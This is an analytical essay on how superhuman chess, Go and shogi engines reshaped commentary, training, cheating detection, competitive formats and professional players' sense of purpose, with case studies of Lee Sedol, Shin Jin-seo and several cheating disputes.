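Broadcasters at first tried to keep engines out of their coverage. During the 2013 world championship the commentators worked without one, although engines were already far stronger than they were. They told viewers they were offering "the human take" for the average player. According to Anicker, the organisers chose this because when a broadcast displayed the best move, the coverage tended to become all about whether the players would find it. But viewers with an engine at home could refute the commentators at once, and distinguished masters sometimes misjudged a position that part of their audience understood better.

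The 2014 championship introduced the compromise that most chess broadcasts still use. An evaluation bar beside the board shows how far the engine's assessment favours one side, but neither the commentators nor the audience see its recommended move. When the bar swings, everyone knows that somebody has made a mistake, and the commentators have to work out what it was. They usually begin from the bar, and they retract or soften an opinion as soon as the bar contradicts it. Anicker concludes that a hybrid "commentator-bar" now does the commentary, rather than a person or a machine. This way of commentating was standard three years before AlphaZero, which is further evidence that deference to engines began earlier than he says.

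The bar helped spectators by showing them who was ahead, since few amateurs can follow a game between grandmasters unaided. Steinar Gunderson, a Norwegian programmer whose website showed Carlsen's games with live Stockfish analysis, told Wilkenfeld that chess on television in Norway depended on computer analysis as well as on Carlsen. The bar also let people who could not have explained the right move criticise Carlsen for missing it. Professionals reasonably complained about this, since players have to find the answer themselves with a clock running, while viewers are shown it.

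Some Go broadcasters have adopted a similar bar, which fills with black and white according to KataGo's win rate and shows the expected margin in points. Nate Morse told Lantz that other broadcasters leave it out, depending on their audience and their own opinions. He finds it useful because judging a Go position means counting up to about 60 points for each side and then estimating everything that isn't settled.

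In *When AI Becomes Routine*, Kwak (2026) examined how Korean commentators talk beside such displays. The study covers 609 YouTube videos from 2016 to 2025, about 1,900 hours in total, from television channels and professionals' own channels. In 54 television broadcasts from 2021 onwards, a graph of the engine's win rate was on screen 98% of the time on average. Yet only 2.63% of sentences mentioned AI or used its characteristic vocabulary, such as win rates and fractional point leads. Over time, commentators named AI less and quoted its figures more. Professionals on their own channels leaned further towards quoting figures than television commentators did.

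Kwak argues that figures without a source are harder to contest. A viewer told that KataGo gives White 83% can ask how long it searched or whether it misjudges this kind of position, whereas "White has 83%" sounds like a fact about the board. This is plausible, though Korean viewers surely know where the figure comes from. Kwak concedes that commentators may be following a broadcasting convention against reading out what is already on the screen. The count also can't measure how far commentators depend on the engine, because someone who glances at the graph and remarks that White is a little better has used none of the keywords.

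### Teachers, masters and women players

Before engines, senior masters settled disputes about which moves were good. In 1996, Go Seigen's criticism was enough to drive an opening move out of professional play. Today a player who doubts such a judgment can check it with an engine in seconds. *Human and Smart Machine Co-Learning with Brain Computer Interface* (2018) describes seven games that Chun-Hsun Chou, a professional of the highest rank, and two other professionals played without a handicap against the Japanese program DeepZenGo. They lost all seven. Chou had helped programmers for years. "I advised computer Go programs; however, I am advised now instead," he said afterwards.

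Rival schools of chess used to promote different principles of good play, and their argument was part of the game's intellectual life because nobody could prove who was right. Anicker writes that only one school is left and that AI tutors teach all its courses. Commentators at the 2024 Candidates Tournament thanked "the silicon overlords" for new ideas, and he thinks they were only half joking. Keymer considers the games of past masters too inaccurate to be relevant to current practice. Older players therefore lost some of the advantage of experience, and Anicker connects this with the falling age of new grandmasters and with Gukesh Dommaraju winning the world title at 18. Online play and better coaching could also have helped young players.

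People kept out of the old training system stood to gain most from engines. In Michelle Kim's feature, which Griffin reprinted, the Go professor Nam Chi-hyung recalls that training used to mean studying under top male players. The most competitive practice took place in male circles that women found hard to enter. Women can now study with the same engine as everyone else.

Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in the game, had better access to expert teaching than most, since her father was a professional and taught her. At first, using the engines meant abandoning what she had learned, and she found that the intuition she had built up over years was wrong. But she also used them to analyse the games of the leading men, who had seemed invincible to her, partly because she had no way to tell how strong they were. The analysis showed her that they too make mistakes and that their moves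 aren't always brilliant, which she says "broke the psychological barrier".

The feature reports that women have climbed the ranks as a result. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. In 2024 Kim Chae-young won the postseason playoffs of the Korean Go League, in which she was the only woman. The successes of two exceptional players don't show whether women as a group have gained on men. Comparing women's and men's move quality before and after 2017 would be a better test.

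In the forum thread that smatovic started, one contributor asked why the gap between men and women in chess has not narrowed, but gave no figures. Another suggested that top-level Go had been less accessible to women because students traditionally lived in the master's house. If that is right, engines should help women most where access to teachers was the main obstacle. Gaessler and Piezunka's finding that early chess computers mainly helped players with few good training partners is consistent with this.

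Distance from the main centres matters less too. Before engines, Morse says, an ambitious player had to trust stronger players and would probably have had to go to Asia to find enough of them. Even in Korea, the number of top professionals to ask is limited. Teachers still have work, because KataGo gives a score without explaining it. In chess, Anicker describes a new type of commentator who isn't an especially strong player and relies on engine analysis to evaluate the game, but is skilled at turning that analysis into a story.

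Morse blames quick answers for the overconfidence he sees in weaker players. He took up Go after Lee Sedol's defeat but before the public had strong engines. After a loss, he guessed where the game had gone wrong and tried something else next time, knowing it was a guess. His complaint is one teacher's impression, but Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, a leading chess grandmaster, describes a related danger. He told Wilkenfeld that if you get used to looking at computer lines, "your brain will not switch on" during a game.

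### An engine that anyone can question

Shin and colleagues' comparison with conscripted soldiers suggests that Go players gained little from superhuman Go until they could run an engine themselves. A commenter on Henrik Karlsson's blog offers a reason. A single move by a strong engine teaches little, because a slight change in the surrounding stones can change the best move, and a student can't guess which details matter. Someone who can run the engine can change those details one at a time and see how the engine responds.

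That required an engine that a private person could afford to build and run. AlphaZero had used thousands of specialised processors for several days, and ELF OpenGo, an open replication, had used thousands of graphics processors for two weeks. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) showed that KataGo could surpass ELF's final version after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Later versions took far more computing. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang and his co-workers, who found the trick that beat KataGo, its last major private run used 28 processors for 14 days, 36 for 24 days and 46 for 119 days. The total was 6,730 processor-days, or more than 18 years on a single processor.

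Since November 2020, volunteers have supplied the computing power by running a program at home that plays KataGo against itself and uploads the games as training material. According to figures posted on KataGo's website after the December 2023 release, 1,092 people had contributed nearly 60 million training games. But the three most active accounts had generated about a third of the training data, and only 43 people had contributed in the latest week. David Wu is still the lead developer.

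Anyone can download KataGo for free, and nobody can take it away from players who already have a copy. Players therefore don't depend on one company for the engine they treat as an authority. DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017, and players had no say in the decision. If the only superhuman engine had stayed inside one company, that company could have decided which professionals could use it and on what terms. Because KataGo is open, its errors are also easier to find and correct, and Morse belongs to an online group that collects them for the developers.

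### Disagreeing with an engine

The best-known exception to complete deference to engines is Shin Jin-seo, who sometimes rejects a KataGo recommendation in his commentaries and gives another move as correct. It is hard to say how often he is right. The obvious check is to let KataGo search the position for longer. If it then switches to Shin's move, the result supports him, but the engine is still the standard he is measured by. If it doesn't, most people will assume he was wrong, and they may occasionally be mistaken.

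The same thing happened to KataGo during its match with Shin in July 2026. Viewers ran their own copies of KataGo with much more computing time, got different moves in some positions, and began to find the official engine's play suspicious.

Morse once tried to correct KataGo himself. While studying a game that the engine had played against itself, he noticed a clever move, about 50 moves further on, that decided the game by two points. He concluded that KataGo's calculations had missed it. The person who had run the game still had the engine's records, which showed that the calculations had included the move all along.

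People have proved KataGo wrong without relying on its own evaluations. Wang's team exploited its weakness in judging nested groups, captured its stones and won. In chess, the complete tables for endings with up to seven pieces can likewise be used to correct any engine. Engines have authority because they win under the rules of the game, so a result under those rules can override their evaluations. In most positions, however, nobody can produce such a result, and the engine's estimate is the best evidence available.

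Most grandmasters who deliberately choose inferior moves, as Praggnanandhaa did at the 2024 Candidates, have checked the move with an engine and accept its evaluation. They are trying to judge what a particular opponent will find difficult that day, which an ordinary evaluation can't determine. Players also discard engine lines that are too complicated for them or don't suit their style. In 2024 one commentator described a "terrible" disconnect between players' computer preparation and their own understanding, and blamed it on an assistant that is far too strong for them.

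Deliberate deviation may even show up in accuracy statistics. Anicker cites a 2024 study by Bilalić and others that found elite chess players had become less precise in the preceding few years but could not explain why. He thinks the players were avoiding well-explored engine lines to confuse their opponents. If so, a sensible decision is lowering their accuracy scores. But faster games could also lower precision, and Anicker offers no test to separate the two explanations.

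Professional Go players defer to AI most when they study. Shin Jin-seo says he has to follow AI's directions "to some extent". Morse's impression is that when top players face one another, they don't use most of what they learn from playing against AI. The claim that players defer completely to machines is therefore most accurate for chess and for the narrow question of which move is objectively best. Players who doubt an engine's evaluation of a move run a longer search or try a newer engine, and hardly ever consult a person.

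### Who decides what kind of chess to play

The most serious recent dispute over what chess should aim for has been between people, rather than between people and machines. FIDE, the world federation, has kept mostly to conventional formats. Chess.com, the largest online platform, has promoted faster and more dramatic ones, with prize funds comparable to those of FIDE's most important events. It also launched an alternative world championship, which it renamed the "global championship" under pressure from FIDE. Carlsen, who is closely affiliated with Chess.com, asked FIDE for more games and shorter time limits in the title match. FIDE refused, and he gave up his title.

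Engines affected the dispute indirectly. The evaluation bar had brought in viewers who could not follow the moves but could enjoy a sudden reversal. That audience gave the platforms money, bargaining power and a reason to prefer formats in which players make more mistakes. In response, some professionals changed their goals and came to see themselves mainly as content creators. One player at the 2024 Candidates said he would not have entered if he could not make videos about his games afterwards.

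People still decided what chess was for, but federations and expert readers of chess magazines lost influence over that decision to platforms, sponsors and a much larger audience. Anicker thinks most people in professional chess gained money and opportunities even as they lost authority to the machines. This was possible because the audience wanted to watch people play. An audience that wanted only the best moves would have been little help to the players.

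## How competition between people was kept going

Chess and Go survived as contests between people because the organisations that run them banned engines during games but let players prepare with them. This requires a way to catch people who break the rule and an audience that cares who found the moves. Anyone who only wants strong chess can watch engines play each other. Wilkenfeld describes an online event in August 2018 where two dozen engines played without a break for a month, and the last two met in a final of two hundred games. That November the chess world watched Carlsen and Caruana play in London, although the best of those engines would have beaten either of them.

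### Engines at home but not at the board

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) define cheating to include the deliberate use of electronic devices or any other source of information or advice during a game. The other sources include books, notes, coaches and spectators, so the ban on engines is part of a wider ban on outside help. A player who brings a phone into the playing hall or refuses a search also breaks the rules. In *Annex 34*, a set of proposals from 2014, FIDE's anti-cheating committee argued that players had to give up some convenience and privacy to protect their own interests.

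These rules don't cover preparation, which can decide a game. Kelemen describes how Vladimir Kramnik and Péter Lékó both used engines to study the same sharp line before a game in their 2004 world championship match. Kramnik's team stopped the computer too early and thought he was safe. Lékó's team let it run longer and saw that Black was winning. Lékó, playing Black, won the game, though Kramnik narrowly kept his title.

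So the ban doesn't stop engines from affecting results, but it means players have to remember what the engine found and play unaided once their preparation runs out. The arrangement is fairer because Stockfish is free, though top players still gain something from rented computers and paid assistants.

### Why one good game proves little

Once a game is over, the moves may be the only evidence of cheating. FIDE's 2024 regulations name only one statistical method as approved, that of Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master. It measures how far a player's agreement with an engine exceeds the level expected for their rating. Regan (2025) explains in *Arbiters Corner April 2025* that the expected agreement with Stockfish 16 varies surprisingly little, from 39% for a player rated 1400 to about 50% at 2100 and 61% at 2800.

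Suppose a player rated 2100 wins a game of 40 moves. Regan's screening test normally starts at move 9, so 32 moves count, and the player matches the engine on 22 of them, or 69%. An accuser could truthfully say that even a player rated 2800 matches only 61% on average. To see how unusual the result is, we can compare the number of matches, m, with the number expected from n moves at a rate p:

z = (m − np) / √(np(1 − p))

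The expected number is 16 and the standard deviation is 2.83, so a score of 22 has a z of about 2.1. If each move is like the toss of a fair coin, an honest player will score 22 or more about once in 40 games. In a tournament with 100 players, two or three should score that high every round.

Cheating at the board is also rare, with Regan's working estimate at about one player in 10,000. If 10,000 players each play one game, we would expect one cheat and about 250 honest players who reach 22 matches. Assuming the cheat reaches 22 too, a player with that score has roughly a 0.4% chance of being the cheat. Regan puts the online rate near one in 50, and the same calculation then gives 45%.

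The expected number of matches also depends on the positions. If 12 of the 32 moves were obvious, almost any player of this strength would have matched the engine on those. Regan's rough figures imply a match rate of about 37.5% on the rest, so we should expect 19.5 matches rather than 16, and z falls to about 1.2. His full test makes this kind of adjustment for every position. Regan told The Spectrum, a student newspaper, that in one game he examined, the American grandmaster Hans Niemann had matched the engine on 71% of the moves. That was about ten points above the usual rate for a player of Carlsen's class, but the model had projected 69% because so many of the best moves were obvious.

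More games make the evidence much stronger. A 2100 player who kept up the 69% rate for nine games of this length would have 198 matching moves out of 288, and a z of 6.4. FIDE presumes cheating at a z of 5.00 in person or 4.25 online, and the player must then rebut the presumption. A z of 2.50 can support other evidence, such as a hidden phone.

An honest player scores 5.00 or higher about once in 3.5 million tests. If one player in 10,000 cheats and every cheater scores that high, the odds that a player with such a score has cheated are about 350 to 1. If only a tenth of cheaters score that high, the odds are about 35 to 1.

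Careful cheats probably don't score that high, so a normal score, like a single high one, is only weak evidence of whether a player cheated. Regan acknowledged to *Time* that a player who consults an engine once or twice a game could gain an advantage without his test detecting it. Caruana said he knew of a cheat whom the test had missed. The grandmaster Evgeny Gleizerov noted that a cheat could also play the engine's fourth or fifth choice instead of its first. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) proposes checking whether a player's accuracy rises just when the positions become difficult. In simulations, this new test caught nearly all blatant cheating but seldom caught subtle help.

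### False accusations and lasting suspicion

Anyone with a laptop can now compare a rival's moves with an engine's, and players were already doing this before engines were much stronger than humans. During the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov's manager published figures suggesting that Topalov's opponent, Vladimir Kramnik, was copying a program. Kenneth Regan, who studies chess cheating, recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022) that he could not reproduce most of the allegations, and that the tool behind them was heavily biased towards finding cheating. According to ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?*, Regan confirmed that Kramnik had matched an engine on more than 80% of his moves in the second game, but many of those moves were forced, and the match rate was normal without them.

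In shogi, officials acted before they had good evidence. In October 2016 the Japan Shogi Association suspended Hiroyuki Miura, a leading professional, days before he was due to play for the Ryūō, one of the game's most valuable titles. Other players had complained that he often left the board during games and that his moves resembled a program's. Miura denied cheating, and the association gave his place in the title match to another player.

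That December, an independent panel reported that it had found no evidence against him. Video did not show the long absence that one opponent had described, and the panel did not accept his match rate as proof because other professionals had similar rates. It still considered the suspension understandable in the circumstances. The association's president resigned. Miura returned to play and later reached a settlement with the association, but he had lost his chance at the title.

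Niemann's case began in September 2022, when he beat Carlsen at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis and Carlsen withdrew from the tournament. *Cheating at chess not again* (2022) recounts that when the two met again online, Carlsen played one move and resigned without comment. Niemann admitted cheating in online games when he was younger, but said he had never cheated in person.

FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* reports that investigators found no basis for Carlsen's accusation that Niemann had cheated in games played in person. FIDE's ethics commission nevertheless cleared Carlsen of making a "reckless or manifestly unfounded" accusation. It fined him €10,000 for withdrawing from the tournament without a valid reason and, as KEYT reported, held that he should have complained to the organisers in confidence. Niemann had sued for $100 million, and Chess Arena's *Magnus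 Carlsen was found guilty and is fined with €10k* reports that the parties settled out of court.

The two findings about Carlsen's accusation can be reconciled because, under FIDE's current rules, an accusation is not manifestly unfounded if a reasonable person, given the evidence, would believe that cheating could have occurred. A player can therefore be wrong about an opponent without deserving punishment. The rule protects people who report honest suspicions, but it did little for Niemann, who could not prove that he had played without help.

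FIDE was stricter with Kramnik, who had by then become an accuser himself. In July 2026 it announced a two-year ban, with the second year suspended, for his public statements about David Navara, the late Daniel Naroditsky and other players. The ethics commission punished him for naming players in public without adequate evidence. It did not decide whether his statistical method worked, because he had not fully disclosed it.

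In his last livestream before his death in October 2025, Naroditsky said, "if I start doing well, people assume the worst of intentions" (Brown, 2026, *Chess federation suspends former world champion*). Kramnik rejected the verdict, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport was scheduled to hear his case on 4 December 2026 (Lenta.ru, 2026, *CAS назначил слушания по делу Крамника*).

FIDE wants players to report their suspicions to officials in private. That would spare innocent people much of the harm of public accusations, but it works only if players trust the officials to investigate. Some cheats will escape any investigation. Online play made investigating harder. In the first year of the pandemic, Regan said that one day could bring him as much work as a year had before.

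### Draws, faster games and shuffled pieces

Chess faced another threat to competition, because accurate players draw more often. Carlsen and Sergey Karjakin drew the last two regular games of their 2016 title match, Carlsen and Caruana drew all twelve in 2018, and Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi drew the first five in 2021. In total, 19 regular world championship games in a row were drawn. TechSpot reports that the 2018 match persuaded many people that slow chess had reached "draw death".

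| World championship match | Regular games | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsen–Karjakin, 2016 | 12 | 10 |
| Carlsen–Caruana, 2018 | 12 | 12 |
| Carlsen–Nepomniachtchi, 2021 | 11 | 7 |
| Ding–Nepomniachtchi, 2023 | 14 | 8 |
| Gukesh–Ding, 2024 | 14 | 9 |

Engines got stronger throughout these years, but the share of draws fell from 83% in the first three matches to 61% in the last two. Luck accounts for some of the 2018 result. If each game has an 83% chance of ending in a draw, twelve games in a row will be drawn about one time in ten. The players' nerves and willingness to take risks also affect results, and five matches are too few to separate these causes.

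Draws were also becoming more common long before engines. Wilkenfeld cites an analysis by the data scientist Randy Olsen in which they became up to three times as frequent after 1850, then declined slightly from about 1990. José Raúl Capablanca's generation worried about draws a century ago. Engines probably made the problem worse at the very top by improving preparation. Go professionals have largely avoided the problem because the half point in komi gives almost every game a winner.

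Carlsen's solution was to play faster games. Players then have less time to work out a defence, so they make more mistakes and preparation counts for less. FIDE refused his request to speed up the title match, but it has since approved a new competition that includes much of what he wanted.

Norway Chess, the company behind the tournament of that name, created the Total Chess World Championship Tour and held a pilot in Budapest in November 2026, with a full tour to follow in 2027. Players compete in blitz games, longer rapid games and still longer "fast classic" games. In a fast classic game each player has 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and FIDE now rates such games as classical chess. According to ChessBase's *Who will become the FIDE World Combined Champion?* (2026), the winner of the series will hold a new FIDE title, and the top two will qualify for the Candidates Tournament.

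The final between Alireza Firouzja and Anish Giri went much as the theory predicts, though a single match is only an illustration. According to Lichess' *Total Chess 2026* (2026), six of their eight blitz games and three of their four rapid games had a winner, but they drew both fast classic games. The match then went to Armageddon, a last game in which a draw counts as a win for Black. Firouzja drew with Black and won the event.

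Carlsen caused the pilot's biggest controversy by not playing some of his games. He skipped two against Bibisara Assaubayeva when his lead was already decisive. He then forfeited three against Vladislav Artemiev while their match was still open, according to ChessBase's *FIDE statement on the conclusion of the Total Chess World Championship Tour* (2026). FIDE referred the matter to its ethics commission. A format with many short games produces more winners, but spectators need to believe that the players are trying to win every game.

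Another answer to preparation is to shuffle the pieces. In Freestyle Chess, which people also call Chess960 or Fischer Random, the organisers draw the arrangement of each side's back row at random. The two bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, and the king must stand between the rooks. There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops, then 6 squares for the queen and 10 ways to place the two knights. The rooks and king have to fill the last three squares in a fixed order, so the total is

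4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960

In Chess960, a player who has memorised twenty moves from the usual position can use them in only one of the 960 starting arrangements. Engines play the other 959 just as easily, but people cannot learn openings for all of them and have to think from the first move.

FIDE has also added this format to its calendar. Carlsen won the first official FIDE Freestyle world championship at Weissenhaus, in northern Germany, in February 2026. He beat Caruana 2.5–1.5 after winning the third game from a lost position, according to FIDE (2026). The knockout games were fast, at 25 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, so Freestyle at this level changes both the starting position and the time control.

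The women played only an exhibition match there, but the 2027 event will have both an open and a women's championship. ChessBase's *Road to Weissenhaus 2027* (2026) reported in August that five players had qualified for each, with three places left in both. Vincent Keymer earned his place, and €60,000, by winning an open tournament in Karlsruhe.

Slow chess from the usual starting position still decides the main world title. The 2026 match in Geneva between Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov began with four draws, like the 2018 match, in which every slow game was drawn. In the fifth game Gukesh offered a queen trade that led to a lost ending. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 5* (2026) called the offer the first major mistake of the match. Sindarov won that game and the next. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026) reported that they drew the tenth game on 6 December after Gukesh missed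 a chance for his largest advantage of the match. Engines are banned from the hall, and even thoroughly prepared players make mistakes there that decide games.

### Teams of a person and an engine

Kasparov hoped for a different kind of competition, in which each player could consult an engine throughout the game. He thought engines would prevent tactical blunders and let players concentrate on strategy, which would raise the level of play. In 1998 he tried it against Topalov in León, Spain, and the match ended 3–3. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without engines. The engines seem to have cancelled much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation, though two short matches are weak evidence.

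The best-known success by people working with machines was in a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of the two. Two American amateurs won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. They were good at deciding which positions to investigate and at comparing different programs' recommendations. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with a machine could matter more than strength at chess.

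A person on such a team can help by directing the engine's search or by overruling its choice of move. Overruling it helps only if the person's corrections gain more than their errors lose. As engines improved, they made fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones were harder for people to recognise. Eventually the best policy for nearly everyone was to accept the engine's move, which left the team no stronger than the engine.

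It is hard to say when teams of people and computers stopped being better than computers alone. Wilkenfeld wrote in 2019 that teams were still better, but gave no results to support this. Anicker puts the change around the arrival of self-taught engines at the end of 2017, and the elite players he quotes from 2023 and 2024 doubted that people still had anything to add. The late 2010s therefore seems a reasonable estimate for games at normal speed, but it rests on opinions. A proper test would pit teams against the same engine running alone on the same hardware.

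Such a test would need an impractical number of games. Suppose that 90% of games end in draws and that a human partner raises the team's expected score from 0.50 to 0.51 per game. The standard deviation of a single result is about 0.16, so the gain would reach two standard errors only after around 1,000 games. A small human contribution could have lasted for years without anyone being able to prove it.

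Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, still allows engines in its main international competitions. Nearly all top-level games there are now draws. The players may still add something to their engines' analysis, but it rarely wins them a game. Chess that pairs people with engines has remained a small specialty, while the versions that exclude engines have kept the large audiences and the prize money.

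### How many people play and watch

Before Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, some commentators expected a defeat to diminish chess. In *How Computers Made Humans Better at Chess*, Morris (2016) contrasts these fears with the 2016 title match in New York, which drew celebrities and press coverage. Chess had been growing more popular in the city for a decade.

The largest growth in chess playing came later, online. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. These totals include abandoned and duplicate accounts, so the number of regular players is much smaller. Even so, the totals are large enough that far more people almost certainly play online now than when engines overtook grandmasters around 2005.

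That gap of fifteen years makes engines an unlikely cause of the boom. In 2020 the pandemic kept people at home, and popular players drew large audiences by streaming their games. That October, Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a chess prodigy, which 62 million households watched at least in part during its first four weeks. In Norway, interest had already risen with Carlsen's success. Engines did help by giving viewers a score to follow, shown as an evaluation bar. Levy Rozman, a chess streamer whom Kelemen quotes, defended this display by saying that people should be able to follow chess in a loud bar.

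Go drew its largest audience for a contest between a person and a machine. DeepMind said more than 200 million people watched Lee Sedol play AlphaGo in 2016. The attention did not produce lasting growth in the game in Japan or South Korea.

In Japan's annual leisure survey, the estimated number of Go players fell from more than ten million in the early 1980s to about two million in 2016, and it has since fallen further. Most of the decline came before AlphaGo, as older players gave up the game and too few young ones replaced them. In South Korea, Myongji University stopped admitting students to the country's only department of Go from 2025, citing a shrinking number of players and its own financial problems.

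Shogi makes it harder to blame engines for Go's decline in Japan. A program beat one of shogi's leading champions in 2017, yet the same leisure survey recorded an increase that year from about five million players to about seven million. This was probably due to Sota Fujii, a 14-year-old professional who won his first 29 official games and became a national celebrity. The number of shogi players later fell back, and the survey's estimates are rough. Even so, shogi grew while Go declined, just after machines had surpassed the experts at both.

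## What players said their work was for

The number of people who play a game is weak evidence of what it means to someone who has played it for a living since childhood. Lee Sedol could have kept earning a living from Go when he retired in 2019, but he said that machines had taken away his reason for playing. Shin Jin-seo trains with a stronger machine every day and says it gives him a reason to keep improving.

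Both may be right, because professionals get different things from their work. Some want to be the best player, while others want to find out the truth about the game, such as which opening moves are good. Some want to create something of their own, such as a style or a new idea that other players recognise as theirs. Most also enjoy playing and the company of other players. A machine that beats everyone ends the hope of being the best player, human or machine, but it is less obvious whether it harms the rest.

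### Lee Sedol, 2016 to 2026

On 8 March 2016, the day before his first game against AlphaGo, Lee Sedol admitted that he might lose. But he said that a computer doesn't understand the beauty of Go, and that "my job is to play Go more beautifully" (Youkyung Lee, *Go master*, 2016). A week later, after losing 4–1, he told reporters that he had enjoyed all five games and that the defeat showed his own weaknesses, not humanity's (Youkyung Lee, *Human Go champ says machine not superior despite 1:4 defeat*, 2016). He had said he would not trade his single win for anything in the world (British Go Association, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*). The match had also made him question some classical beliefs about Go, and he said he had more studying to do. At that point, losing to AlphaGo does not seem to have spoiled his interest in the game.

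When Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, he told the Yonhap news agency he had realised that he would not be at the top even if he became number one, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN Business, 2019). He was 36 and had been a professional for 24 years. Gizmodo Australia gives a second reason, a dispute with the Korea Baduk Association, which regulates the profession, so his retirement can't be attributed to AI alone.

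One ranking placed Lee Sedol fourth among human players in January 2016, according to a commenter on *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*. He had also spent his youth behind Lee Changho, who seemed unbeatable. In a television interview in June 2020, which Kim Seul-gi reported in *Lee Sedol*, he called Lee Changho "the AlphaGo of that time". In 2001 he won the first two games of a final against Lee Changho, lost the next three and wept. Two years later he beat him, and laughed harder than he ever had over Go. A player could catch even a very strong human rival. Lee Sedol had managed without the top position before, so what he lost to the machines was probably the chance of reaching it.

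In the same interview he said he had approached Go as a scholar and an artist, and that AI had made him doubt whether it was that valuable. He said that if he could start again, he would learn Go but not turn professional.

In March 2024 Lee took part in events for Google Korea's twentieth anniversary. In *8 years later* (2024), a post on Google's blog, he wrote that AlphaGo had amazed him and that he was quite optimistic about AI. He was less cheerful in an interview with Google Korea that month, described in Asia Economy's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, where he said that AlphaGo had no rhythm and played so well that he felt alienated. He was much more negative in a New York Times interview published that July, which The Star reprinted as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024). He said that losing had meant "my entire world was collapsing" and that he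 retired because he could no longer enjoy the game.

By 2026 Lee Sedol was talking mostly about art and originality. In Michelle Kim's feature, which Griffin reprinted, he said, "I learned Go as an art," and added that copying moves from an answer key is not art. He used to inspire fans by advancing Go technique, and that reason for playing had vanished. In August he explained this more fully to 연 (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*. He had expected to develop Go technique or show others a broad direction, but once he had to understand and follow AI, he could not see how he would lead anyone. He joked that he was the first person to lose his job to AI, but said he would certainly play AlphaGo again, with better preparation.

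The reason he gave in 2019 was about rank, and the one he gave in 2026 was about authorship. He may have settled on the second explanation in hindsight, after interviewers had asked him the same question for ten years. But he was already talking about beauty before he lost, which suggests that the artistic reason was there from the start. If so, having the machine's answers available hurt him more than losing the match did.

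Lee has not given up on the game entirely. He told Kim that every Go player dreams of a masterpiece, a flawless game between equals, and that AI might help people play one. In September 2026, according to the Korean newspaper 파이낸셜뉴스, he compared the gap between himself and Shin to the gap between heaven and earth, and said Go had shown how quickly people improve when they learn from AI. Lee can believe without contradiction that the players have become much better and that what he wanted from Go is gone.

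### Players who carried on

Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat 5–0 in October 2015, said the games had made him a better player and let him see things he had not seen before. By the following March his world ranking had risen from 633rd to around 300th, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. DeepMind had by then taken him on as an adviser, so he could learn from AlphaGo in a way few players could, and he also had a reason to speak well of it. He had less to lose than Lee, because hundreds of people already played better than he did and one more strong player did not threaten his position or how he saw himself.

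Ke Jie did hold the top position. In March 2016 he said it was only a matter of time before AI overtook players like him. A player at his level could hardly improve, whereas AlphaGo could play hundreds of practice games a day. He thought this looked bad for professionals but good for publicity. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) describes apocalyptic predictions on social media when he lost in May 2017. Some people later said that the veteran champion Nie Weiping, who commentated, had come to sound the death knell of the game he had helped popularise. Ke went on to win several more major international titles. In 2021 he complained about repeated openings, so by then he missed variety and invention more than being the best.

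Shin is the clearest case of a player who found a new purpose in the machine. Before a match, he spends most of his waking hours with KataGo, asking why it chose each move, and calls this "almost like an ascetic practice". He told Kim that he can't be arrogant with AI around. He also thinks he can tell a story through his games that no machine could. After he lost the first game to KataGo in July 2026, he regretted the quality of his play and wanted to show the fans something better, as Morse told Lantz. So he cares about truth, improvement and an audience, and he can pursue all three while losing to an engine.

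Being the best human still matters to him as well, though it is not always pleasant. In his autobiography he compares it to being the final boss in a video game, whom everyone else is trying to defeat. Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4* describes this as a title of pressure rather than glory. At the 25th Nongshim Cup, a team event between Korea, China and Japan, he won six games in a row to take the cup for Korea after all four of his teammates had been knocked out. The pressure came from the people he was playing against and for, so no engine could have relieved it.

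Shin was fifteen when Lee lost, so he learned Go before machines surpassed the best players and matured afterward. Chess has a full generation of players who have only known the game since machines became stronger than people. Gukesh Dommaraju was born in 2006, the year after the last human win under regular conditions that Kelemen records, and learned chess at seven. When he won the world title in 2024, he wept and said he had been dreaming of it for more than ten years. He wanted to be the best human player, and it does not seem to have troubled him that a phone could beat him.

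Some professionals worked to become stronger rather than to reach the top. Kazuki Kimura, a shogi professional, gave a university lecture in 2018, the year after a program beat the reigning champion. In the published text, *人工知能について思うこと* ("Thoughts on artificial intelligence"), he said that since primary school he had thought only of becoming stronger. He had been a professional for twenty years without winning a major title, and he won his first in September 2019, at the age of 46.

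### Interviews with larger groups

Individual players' views may not be typical. Kim Ouweleen asked sixteen of the top players in Europe, seven professionals and nine strong amateurs, how they had felt about Lee's defeat and what they expected for Go. Their answers appeared in *AlphaGo and the future of go* (Ouweleen, 2016), five months after the match.

Most players were shocked, and most were hopeful. Thomas Debarre of France called the news fantastic because people would discover so much about the game, though he regretted that cold winning statistics would replace its "romantic" side. Ali Jabarin of Israel was sad that Go had lost some of its mystery. Three players worried about cheating online, and one of them, Lukas Krämer of Germany, said he loved Go because it sets his mind directly against an opponent's. Artem Kachanovskyi of Ukraine said "Go is for humans" and would rather have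 practised against Lee than AlphaGo.

None of the sixteen players said that the game had lost its point. But Europeans had always known that much stronger players lived in Asia, so few of them could have been playing to be the best in the world. They also answered before anyone could run a superhuman engine at home, so they didn't yet know what it would be like to study by checking their moves against one.

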